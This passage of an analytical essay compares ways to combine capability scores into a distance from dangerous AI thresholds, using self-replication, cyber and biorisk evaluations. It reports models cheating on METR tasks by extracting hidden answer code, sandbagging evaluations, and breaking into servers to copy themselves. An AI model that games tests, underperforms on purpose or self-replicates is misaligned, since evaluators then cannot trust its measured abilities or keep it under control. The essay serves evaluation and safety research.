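The success rate at the required level is the easiest common unit, because evaluators can convert most other results into it. They can count the share of laboratory instructions that score at least 5 out of 10, read a success rate off METR's curve for a task of the required length, or count only the runs that succeeded without forbidden help. A score relative to experts is harder to convert. Evaluators first need to decide what mark would be good enough, and then go back to the individual answers to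 see how often the model reached it. (Cost is another possible unit, but it is more useful for comparing whole pathways.)

### Errors that make a model look too far away

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by improving its instructions, tools and computing budget. Weak elicitation makes shortfalls look larger than they are. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, without changing the model itself, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

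GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles, when it ran in software with special features for OpenAI's models. It scored 62.7% in the test's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but evaluators judging distance from a misuse threshold should use the best setup that an attacker could plausibly obtain or build, even if no other model has the same advantage.

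Safety filters can also lower a score without reducing the underlying ability. Tamindir reports that filters lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra moved into first place when the testers left out the three domains where the filters operated. Refusals are reassuring only if attackers can't get around them, and AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Evaluators should therefore measure the ability with the filters off and assess the filters separately.

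A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for unprompted reasoning about underperforming, and found none. This is only partly reassuring because the search relied on what models wrote while working, and AISI warns that a model could sandbag without writing down any such reasoning. AISI also warns that its monitors become less accurate on harder tasks, which are often the ones that matter for a threshold.

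### Errors that make a model look too close

Simplified tests are probably the most common reason for underestimating a shortfall. A benchmark usually has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, while real tasks often have neither. METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work at those companies than benchmark horizons suggest. He uses little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

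Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a mid-2025 trial in which novices did laboratory work, some with AI models and others with only the internet. The models helped less than many experts had predicted, in contrast to the benchmark results. AISI's internal studies, however, found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Beating experts at written troubleshooting shows that a model can give good written advice, but whether a novice can follow that advice in the laboratory has to be measured separately.

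Models can also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. An evaluator who counts them as successes will overestimate the model's ability at the intended task, though finding the hidden code may be evidence of another ability the threshold requires, such as breaking into computer systems.

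### Tests at their limits, and small samples

When a model gets nearly every question right, the test can no longer show how good the model is. This doesn't matter if the required level is below the test's ceiling, because the evaluator only needs to know that the model has reached that level. If the required level is above the ceiling, even a perfect score doesn't show how far the model falls short. Prunty and colleagues assembled more than 19,000 questions, but none reached level 5 on any of their final scales and few reached level 4. A model could answer all of them correctly without showing that it could handle a level-5 task.

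A model can improve a great deal at a task while still scoring zero. Testing it on easier versions of the task, or measuring how much help it needs, may reveal this progress.

Small samples add random error in both directions. AISI usually repeats each task ten times. If a model succeeds nine times in ten, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate on that task runs from about 60% to 98%. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether a model can do a component reliably or only slightly more often than not. Having too few tasks causes a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in METR's original set were between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. METR has since enlarged the set.

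### Models X and Y

Suppose that evaluators have dealt with all of these problems and have accurate scores for two invented models. The threshold has one pathway, which requires five components, and no human helper can supply any of them. The evaluators test each component from a fresh start, so a failure on one does not prevent them from measuring the next.

Maria's required level combined the difficulty of the cake with how often she had to succeed. Here the evaluators fix the difficulty and quality that the pathway needs, and the score is the model's chance of meeting both on one attempt. A score of 1 would mean the model always succeeds.

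| Component | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If model X is very good at four of the five required abilities but nearly always fails the fifth, and model Y is mediocre at all five, which is closer to the threshold?

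## Combining the shortfalls by averaging

Under the averaging rule, model X is closer to the threshold than model Y. The mean of its five scores is 0.77, while Y's is 0.60. This is strange for a threshold that requires all five abilities, since X fails at one of them nine times in ten. The result also depends on which average the evaluator uses.

### Four averages

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. If the required level on each component is 1, the mean shortfall is 1 minus the mean score, which is 0.23 for X and 0.40 for Y.

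In a weighted mean, the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1. Suppose the fifth component gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally. X's mean falls to 0.52 and Y's stays at 0.60. Y is ahead whenever the fifth component has more than about 40% of the weight. Because the ranking depends on the weights, evaluators should choose and justify them before seeing the scores.

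The count of components passed is the share on which the model reaches a pass mark. X passes four of the five whether the mark is 0.6 or 0.9. Y passes all five at 0.6 and none at 0.9, so changing the pass mark can reverse the order of the two models.

To get the geometric mean, the evaluator multiplies the five scores together and takes the fifth root. X's scores multiply to 0.0772 and Y's to 0.0778. The fifth roots are 0.599 and 0.600, so Y is slightly ahead.

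X loses its lead because the arithmetic mean compares the models by differences and the geometric mean compares them by ratios. X is ahead by 0.35 on each of the first three components and by 0.30 on the fourth, a total of 1.35, and behind by only 0.50 on the fifth. X's first three scores are each 1.58 times Y's, and its fourth is 1.5 times Y's. The product of these four ratios is 5.95, but Y's fifth score is 6 times X's, so Y has a slightly higher geometric mean.

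### From full compensation to none

The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family called power means. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the power mean is:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean is calculated by raising each score to the power p, taking the arithmetic mean, and raising the result to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is just the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean.

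*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calls p a compensability exponent because it determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, a gain of ten points on any component offsets a loss of ten points on any other. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more. In the limit as p goes to minus infinity, the power mean equals the lowest score, so no strength elsewhere can compensate for it.

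| Exponent p | Name | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Minus infinity | Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Y's average is the same for every p because its scores are all equal. X is ahead of Y for any p clearly above 0 and behind for any p below 0. Choosing an average therefore means deciding how much one ability can compensate for another, even if the evaluator doesn't think of it that way.

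A surplus in one ability can also compensate for a shortfall in another. Maria needs to succeed nine times in ten at each of baking, icing and driving. If she bakes and drives perfectly but ices correctly only seven times in ten, her mean score is 90%, so she appears to have reached the required level even though her icing is below it. An evaluator can prevent this by averaging the shortfalls instead, counting any surplus as a shortfall of zero. Maria's mean shortfall is then 6.7 percentage points. It reaches zero only when all three abilities are good enough, so it correctly shows when she crosses the threshold, but it can still be misleading about how close she is before then.

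### The self-replication scores

Real results are harder to interpret when only the average is available. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations in AISI's self-replication benchmark. By summer 2025, two models succeeded on them more than 60% of the time. The 11 evaluations cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying onto that compute and persisting there.

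The increase is good evidence that models improved at the kinds of task tested. But 60% is not the chance that a model would replicate itself, because the tests covered the tasks separately. Nor does it show that the models were 60% of the way to the threshold. One model could score about 60% by succeeding at every task six times in ten, and another could score 64% by always succeeding at seven tasks and always failing the other four. If those four were the persistence tasks, the second model could not complete the chain.

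The nine evaluations outside the 11 add more uncertainty. If all 20 counted equally and the 11 averaged 60%, the overall average could be anywhere from 33% to 78%.

AISI's breakdown by stage shows that in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and compute but struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep access to it. The breakdown includes obtaining money, which is not among the areas AISI lists for the 11 tasks, so the two sets of results may not cover exactly the same tests. For a threshold that requires copies to keep running, these weaknesses matter more than the headline figure. A separate benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), also found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including difficulty retaining context.

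Even the strong early stages were simplified versions of real tasks. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete several actions in a row without being noticed. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself.

Copying has probably improved since then. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a server and installed a working model in 81% of the runs by Air and colleagues in 2026, while Live in the Future reports that Anthropic's flagship model from a year earlier succeeded in about 6%. The 2026 runs didn't test persistence against defenders, the other late-stage weakness, so they provide little evidence about whether models have overcome it.

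### A warning line that counted tasks

AISI reported its average as a trend. Anthropic once used a count of tasks to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) included a warning line for autonomous replication with two parts:

- A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.
- It reached the line if it passed at least 50% of the tasks.

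The policy listed five tasks as placeholders, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They ranged from adding a feature to web software to writing a program that spreads between undefended machines. A model had to pass three of the five to reach the line.

Anthropic deliberately set both numbers low. It expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved to a much higher one, and it chose 50% as a safety buffer. The tasks were simpler precursors of replication, and the aim was to give warning before a model could replicate.

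This rule would almost certainly put both model X and model Y over the threshold. Y would be nearly sure to succeed at least once in ten tries on every component. X would be nearly sure to do so on four components and would have a 65% chance on the fifth (1 − 0.9¹⁰, assuming independent attempts). The rule is useful as an early warning but doesn't distinguish between the two models.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family, failed at least three of the five tasks, which put it below the threshold under this rule. For some tasks, Anthropic began with an easier version, since a model that failed it would also fail the full one. This is an efficient way to show that a model is below the threshold, but "at least three" failures could mean that the model passed two tasks, one or none.

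The count also left out partial progress. The model passed a simplified version of one task and fine-tuned a smaller language model than another task required, but it got stuck when the training involved several chips. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the next model might reach the threshold would learn more from these details than from the count.

More seriously, the rule treated the tasks as interchangeable. A model could reach the line by passing three tasks that didn't include spreading to another machine. The rule could also miss a dangerous model. One of the tasks was to fine-tune a model so that it misbehaved on cue, which isn't on any of the replication pathways set out earlier. A model that could break into systems and spread, but failed the other three tasks, would have scored 40% and stayed below the line.

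*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objects that the line is difficult to quantify in terms of risk to society. That seems right, because the same 60% could come from ten different sets of three tasks, some much more worrying than others.

Anthropic's rule for cyber abilities in the same model card required the model to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of six classes of test. It also required expert security researchers to judge that the successful attempts showed real skill. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one task, but the experts were not concerned because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step.

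Anthropic has since replaced the replication rule. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* instead describes an autonomy threshold in words, as the ability to do complex AI research tasks independently. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after the original, the latest from February 2026.

### The dispute over averaged AGI scores

The most explicit argument about averaging concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult, whom an AGI must at least equal in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. It divides these abilities into ten domains, based on a widely used theory of human intelligence, and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

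GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 of the 10 available points for general knowledge. It got no points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

Fourati objects that an arithmetic mean lets the strong domains make up for the missing one. He recalculated the scores with other values of p, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%.

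| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The last row shows the measure Fourati recommends. It gives a model some credit for its strengths but lowers its score if they are uneven. On this measure, model X would score about 0.58 and Y 0.60.

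GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since one of its scores is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with one millionth. Using one ten-thousandth instead would have given about 25%. The 16% therefore depends partly on that choice, and so, to a lesser extent, does the 24%.

Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because GPT-5 could have scored close to the arithmetic mean of 58% on an easier test.

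Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum can obscure critical failures. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores as well as the total. For judging a threshold, the domain scores are more useful than a different average, because a lower total shows that something is wrong but not which ability is missing.

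The two sides also agree that a model reaches 100% only by getting full marks in all ten domains, because no domain can contribute more than its 10%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, notes that the definition fixes the domains in advance, so a system cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset. The two sides disagree about what a score of 57% means. A model can cross a lower line, such as the 50% in Anthropic's early rule, with several abilities missing.

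A strength can sometimes make up for a weakness, however. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers making up for missing long-term memory by letting models take in very large amounts of text at once. This is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, but it may be enough for shorter ones. An evaluator who finds such a workaround should list it as an alternative for the tasks where it works. An average would let every strength make up for every weakness, even where no workaround exists.

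The AGI score was not designed to measure distance from a dangerous threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI separately from "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say that such types of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

### The case for averaging

Averages are less sensitive to noise than individual scores. If evaluators test each of model Y's components ten times, the standard error of each score is about 15 percentage points. The standard error of the mean of all five scores is about 7 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

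The geometric mean is much less stable than the arithmetic mean when a score is low. Model X has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts at its fifth component. Its measured geometric mean would then be zero instead of the true 0.60. Its arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.77 to 0.75 if the other scores were accurate.

Averages also track general progress. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI abilities correlate highly with the computing power used to train a model, so components often improve together. Claude 3 Opus's failures fit this pattern, since Anthropic attributed most of them to general weaknesses such as giving up too easily, making simple mistakes and being unable to debug errors. A new model without those weaknesses could improve on several tasks at once. An average would reflect improvement on any of them, whereas the lowest score changes only when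 the weakest component does.

The third advantage of averaging is that the evaluator doesn't need to know the exact pathway. Suppose an evaluator mistakenly adds a sixth component that the outcome doesn't require, and both models score zero on it. The arithmetic means fall to 0.64 for X and 0.50 for Y, which are too low but keep the models in the same order. Both geometric means fall to zero, so they no longer show which model is ahead. When nobody yet knows which abilities are necessary, an arithmetic mean is a reasonable summary of whether models are getting better at the relevant kind of work.

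### Where averaging fails

Once the evaluator knows which abilities are necessary, averaging is flawed because it can give a high score to a model that lacks one of them. A model with perfect scores on four required components and zero on the fifth has a mean of 0.80, higher than both X and Y, but it can't complete the pathway.

The average also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the list of components. If the evaluator splits X's first component into three parts and X scores 0.95 on each, X's mean rises from 0.77 to 0.82 even though the model hasn't changed. A long list of easy steps can make almost any model look close to a threshold.

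When a threshold has several pathways, averaging can also understate how close a model is. The replication threshold for a model whose weights are already public has two pathways, with seven components between them: getting money, passing identity checks, renting servers, finding suitable servers, breaking in, copying and persisting. Suppose one model scores 100% on the last four and zero on the first three, and another scores 100% on everything except persisting, where it scores zero. The first model can replicate by breaking into servers but averages only 57%, while the second averages 86% and can't replicate by either pathway.

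## Combining the shortfalls by the weakest ability

The weakest-link rule ranks models only by their largest shortfall. It places model Y closer to the threshold than model X, because X nearly always fails the fifth component, while Y succeeds six times in ten at each of the five.

### The formula

Let s₁ to sₙ be a model's measured levels on the components of a pathway, and r₁ to rₙ the required levels in the same unit. The distance along that pathway is:

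max(0, r₁ − s₁, r₂ − s₂, …, rₙ − sₙ)

The zero prevents a surplus from counting, so the distance is zero only when every component has reached its required level. If every required level is 1, the distance is 0.90 for X and 0.40 for Y. When all the required levels are equal, the lowest score has the largest shortfall, so an evaluator can report the lowest score instead, which is 0.10 for X and 0.60 for Y.

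When the required levels differ, the binding component may not be the one with the lowest score. Suppose Maria's couple don't mind rough icing, so she needs to get it right only six times in ten, and she manages five. She needs to deliver the cake intact nine times in ten, and she manages seven. Icing is her lowest score, but driving is her binding component because it falls 20 percentage points short and icing falls only 10 short.

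If a threshold has several pathways, the evaluator calculates the distance along each and takes the smallest, since the model needs only one. This correctly orders the two replication models that the average ranked wrongly. The one that can replicate by breaking into servers has a distance of zero, while the one that can't persist has the largest possible distance on both pathways.

The minimum also depends less than the average on how finely the evaluator divides the list. Splitting X's first component into three raised X's average but left its minimum at 0.10. Splitting the weakest component, though, does change the minimum. Suppose X's fifth component consists of two independent steps, and X completes each about 32% of the time (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.10). Listing them separately raises X's minimum from 0.10 to 0.32, even though the model hasn't changed.

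### Why one inability can be enough

The argument for the rule is that if every pathway to the outcome requires a component the model can't do and nobody else will supply, the model can't bring about the outcome, however good it is at everything else. The rule can save a lot of testing, because evaluators can start with the component the model is most likely to fail and stop if the model fails it.

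"Can't" usually means that the model falls below the required level, and that level has to account for repeated attempts. With a success rate of 0.10 on its fifth component, X is nearly unable to do it if a single failure ends the whole attempt. If X can easily try again and can tell when it has succeeded, it will probably succeed within ten tries.

Developers can use the same deduction in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI models that might help with cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that a model couldn't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. They chose this kind of argument because it was the simplest and best understood.

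Their worked example concerns a person with technical skills but no security expertise, who uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the model could make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. The evaluators give the model two sets of exercises, one on finding software vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. If it scores below the pass mark on either set, they conclude that this scenario is not a concern.

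The argument needs these premises:

1. The attack requires both discovering and exploiting a vulnerability.
2. The exercises are close enough to real attacks that a model which fails them would also fail in practice.
3. The pass mark separates help that would make a practical difference from help that wouldn't.
4. The evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.
5. The model scored below the pass mark on at least one set.

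The first premise uses the weakest-link rule, but the template is not entirely clear about it. Goemans and colleagues describe the scenario as discovery "and" exploitation in one sentence and as "discovering or exploiting" in the next. If either ability would be enough to cause harm, evaluators can dismiss the scenario only if the model fails both sets. The premise is also false if the attacker can get one of the two elsewhere, for example by using a vulnerability that someone has already published.

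Developers can extend the conclusion from one scenario to conventional cyberattacks in general only if they have tested the "easiest" scenarios, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. A model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. Goemans and colleagues handle new kinds of attack separately, by monitoring for them after release, because nobody can list in advance the abilities that an unknown attack requires.

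They also list ways the argument could fail. One is that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly, for example because of commercial pressure to release it. The weakest-link rule makes this worse, since a single badly chosen test can clear the model. Weak elicitation on a single component can do the same, and a model that underperformed on purpose would need to do so on only one. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that leading models were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance, but AISI has since confirmed that models can do it when told to.

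The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities instead. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the first four premises and her doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. A second failed component would make the conclusion more secure, because it could still hold if she were wrong about the first. The weakest-link formula doesn't count that extra evidence.

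Inability arguments also go out of date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as a list of capability "red lines" with evidence that the model has not crossed them. That evidence applies only to the model and tools that the evaluators tested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that a safety case should be kept up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. For example, Anthropic's case for low biological risk weakened once its models passed most of the quick tests.

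### Technology readiness levels

Engineers have used a similar rule for decades. A technology readiness level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 that describes how thoroughly engineers have demonstrated a technology. At level 1 they have observed the basic principles, at level 4 a component has worked in a laboratory, at level 6 they have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the system has worked on real missions. NASA developed the scale in the 1970s, and the US Department of Defense has required it for new procurement programmes since 2001 (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015, *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*).

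NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering guidance, gives a system the lowest technology readiness level (TRL) of any element in it. A spacecraft with one element at TRL 2 is at TRL 2, however mature its other elements are.

There is some evidence that immature parts hold back whole programmes. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. The rest averaged 32% growth in development costs and a 20-month delay. This doesn't prove that the lowest level predicts delays and overruns better than the average level. The programmes with immature technologies may also have been more ambitious in other ways.

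When engineers put a flight-proven component into a different design or environment, NASA lowers its technology readiness level from 9 to 5, at least until they have analysed how much the change matters. AI evaluators could treat benchmark scores similarly. A model that reliably breaks into one kind of practice server has demonstrated the ability there, but its score for a defended network should be provisional.

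Taking the minimum also has the advantage that it only requires levels to be ranked, as they are on the TRL scale. Level 5 is above level 4, but the step between them may be much bigger or smaller than the step from 7 to 8. This makes an average of levels hard to interpret, but the lowest level still has a clear meaning if every component is on the same scale. AI evaluators often have only rough ratings such as "novice" and "expert", which is a practical reason to prefer the minimum. They still have to check that "expert" represents a comparable level on each component.

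### The integration objection and system readiness levels

The main engineering objection to taking the lowest TRL is that a system can fail even when all its parts work. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies separately, but one used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

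NASA's guidance allows for this. If engineers have never integrated the elements, the system gets a lower level than any of them, and experienced engineers judge how much lower. Other users may skip this step. A consultant in the oil and gas industry told Olechowski and colleagues that assessors typically rate each component without considering its interfaces with other components.

Sauser and colleagues proposed a system readiness level (SRL) to measure integration explicitly. It adds a second scale from 1 to 9, the integration readiness level (IRL), which rates each connection between two technologies. The calculation has four steps:

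1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they run up to 1.
2. For each technology, multiply the TRL of every technology it connects to by the IRL of that connection, and add the results. Include the technology itself, with an IRL of 1.
3. Divide this sum by the number of terms in it, to get the technology's own SRL.
4. Average these SRLs over all the technologies.

Sauser and colleagues illustrate the method with notional figures for a naval system of 20 technologies. Technology 11 is fully mature, at TRL 9. But it connects to two technologies at TRL 6, and both connections are only at IRL 5. Its own SRL is therefore:

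(1 × 1 + 5/9 × 6/9 + 5/9 × 6/9) / 3 = 0.58

Under the lowest-TRL rule, Technology 11 would have counted as one of the system's strengths. But its SRL is the lowest of the 20, so the method does draw attention to poor integration. The average for the whole system is 0.76.

That last step brings averaging back, so a system with one essential connection missing could still have a high SRL if its other parts were mature enough. Sauser and colleagues object that judging a system only by its lowest SRL would lose sight of the technologies that are ahead. They recommend looking at the whole range as well as the average, so that managers can move money from the parts that are ahead to those that are behind. This is a good reason to keep all the scores when planning the work, but it doesn't show that the average indicates whether the system will function.

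Kujawski (2013) makes a different objection in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, which is that TRLs and IRLs are ordinal. They give an order but not equal steps, so multiplying and adding them produces numbers that only look like measurements. Jimenez and Mavris, whose criticism Olechowski and colleagues summarise, also object to the averaging and would instead write integration requirements into the description of each TRL.

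The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the US government's audit office, nonetheless reports that several development programmes have successfully used the wider method built around the SRL, though that method has a shorter record than the TRL.

An evaluator of AI models can list the handovers between stages as components, which accounts for integration without averaging. Maria would then need a separate score for icing a cake she has just baked, and if that were her lowest score, the handover would be her binding component.

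### When the weakest ability is not needed

The weakest-link rule depends entirely on the component where the model does worst, so a mistake about that component can make the estimated distance badly wrong. Suppose the evaluators discover that an attacker could hire someone to do X's fifth component. X's minimum rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and its distance falls from 0.90 to 0.10. Its arithmetic mean rises only from 0.77 to 0.94.

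The danger is greatest when the weakest component has long been an obstacle, because other people then have the most reason to find a way around it. Evaluators should therefore look hardest for alternatives to the component that keeps the model far from the threshold, as with identity checks in the replication example.

### Two models with the same minimum

Model Z, also invented, scores 0.10 on all five components. Under the weakest-link rule, it is as far from the threshold as model X, which scores at least 0.90 on four of the five. But if developers raised the fifth component to 0.95 in both models, X's minimum would rise to 0.90 and Z's would stay at 0.10.

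The rule can also hide progress. If Z's successor had X's scores, it would have mastered four of the five abilities, but a developer who tracked only the minimum would see no change. The next model might then close almost the whole measured gap to the threshold.

According to NASA's guidance, the lowest TRL doesn't show how many elements are immature. The guidance covers this in a second assessment, the "advancement degree of difficulty", which estimates what it would take to raise each technology to the level it needs. AI evaluators could also supplement the largest shortfall with the number of components below the required level. This would distinguish X from Z, but it wouldn't show how hard each remaining component is to improve.

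### Noise makes the minimum too low

When scores contain random error, the lowest measured score tends to be lower than the lowest true score. Suppose that a model's true level is 0.60 on all five components, as Y's is, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each score is right on average. But the evaluator picks out the lowest of the five, which is usually one with an unlucky error. The smallest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected minimum is:

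0.60 − 1.16 × 0.10 ≈ 0.48

The error grows with the number of components. With ten components at 0.60, the expected minimum is about 0.45, and with twenty it is about 0.41. A more detailed list can make a model look further from the threshold only because it has more chances for an unlucky result.

Small samples make the problem worse. If evaluators test each of Y's components ten times, its lowest measured score will average about 0.42. X's lowest score will still average 0.10, because its fifth component is so far below the others that it will almost always score lowest. The measured difference between the two minimums will therefore average about 0.32, while the true difference is 0.50.

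This bias makes a model appear safer than it is. Evaluators can reduce it by using one set of attempts to find the weakest component and a fresh set to measure it. The second score no longer benefits from the bad luck that led them to choose that component. (If they chose the wrong component, the new score will tend to be slightly too high, which is the safer mistake.)

They can also check how high the component's true success rate could plausibly be. One success in ten attempts gives a 95% Wilson interval from about 2% to 40%. The component is therefore clearly short of a required rate of 90%, but ten attempts are too few to show that it is short of 30%.

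Even a perfectly measured minimum is only an upper limit on the chance of completing the whole pathway. Y's minimum of 0.60 means that it would succeed at most six times in ten.

### The dispute over hands-on laboratory skill

The most important dispute about a weakest link is about tacit knowledge in biology. Tacit knowledge is skill learned through practice and hard to put into words, such as noticing that an experiment is going wrong. If making a biological weapon requires a lot of it, a model that gives excellent written advice could still leave a novice far from succeeding.

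In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that the physical stages are the obstacle. Access to information is typically only an early stage in the biorisk chain. Someone then has to make a hazardous agent and release it, which requires specialist training, equipment and materials. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The likelihood of an attack could therefore remain low even if models made planning much easier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly concludes that turning a model's information into a pathogen would still require laboratory skills.

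Peppin and colleagues also review the experiments available at the time. In a study by RAND, 45 participants worked in groups to plan an attack, some using only the internet and others using a language model too. The groups with a model did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI tested 100 people, half with biology doctorates and half undergraduates, and found no statistically significant uplift either. An earlier study had suggested that models could help students with no scientific training, but it had no comparison group using only the internet.

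These experiments support the argument less than they first appear to. They measured information and planning, and OpenAI noted that such studies do not test whether anyone could physically build a threat. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study linking access to information through a model to the later stages. Their case that hands-on skill is the binding component therefore rests on general knowledge of laboratory work, not on measurements of novices attempting it with a model's help. A study with 45 participants can also easily miss a moderate effect, and the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier.

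In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments have assumed. They present examples that they say show models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. If they are right, written guidance can supply much of what evaluators have treated as a separate, physical skill, and the ability that seemed to block the pathway has a much smaller shortfall.

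A person guided by a model can still fail. Brent and McKelvey's examples are good evidence that models have the relevant information, but weaker evidence about how often people would fail while following it.

The two sides agree more about what to measure. Peppin and colleagues recommend analysing the whole chain, including skills, materials and facilities. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that follow the structure of the task and cover each key element of success. Either approach would test the supposed weakest link directly. The public may not see all of the results, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers keep key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse.

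Models now beat experts at written troubleshooting, so a lack of good troubleshooting advice is no longer a plausible weakest link. For a novice working alone, hands-on skill may well still be the weakest link. But the mid-2025 laboratory trial and AISI's internal studies give conflicting results on how much models help novices with the physical work, and this evidence is too mixed to support a safety case that depends on hands-on skill remaining the weakest link.

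Hands-on skill could also stop being necessary before models become better at teaching it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI tools as components of increasingly automated biological workflows. If machines can do the physical work in a stage, access to those machines can substitute for personal skill, so the evaluator has to measure how hard that access is to get.

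The answer also depends on who is using the model. The people in the 30,000 estimate already have laboratory skills, so the binding component for them, if there is one, must be something else. The *International AI Safety Report* found that AI was lowering some barriers for experts as well as novices. Suppose X's fifth component is hands-on skill. X's distance would be 0.90 for a novice who depends on the model for everything, but 0.10 for a trained biologist who needs its help only with the other four. An evaluator should report both figures and say which of these users the threshold is meant to cover.

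## Combining the shortfalls along whole pathways

Maria bakes well enough nine times in ten, ices well enough five times in ten, and drives well enough nine times in ten. If success at each task is independent of the others, an acceptable cake reaches the wedding 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405 of the time, or about four times in ten. Neither her average score, 0.77, nor her lowest, 0.5, gives that figure.

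### Multiplying the stages

The chance of completing a pathway with n stages is:

P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage n, given all the earlier stages)

This holds for any chain by the definition of conditional probability. The second factor for Maria is her chance of icing a cake she has just baked, which may differ from her chance of icing a practice cake. Evaluators usually have only scores from separate tests, so they often multiply those scores and assume independence, meaning that passing one stage doesn't change the chance of passing another.

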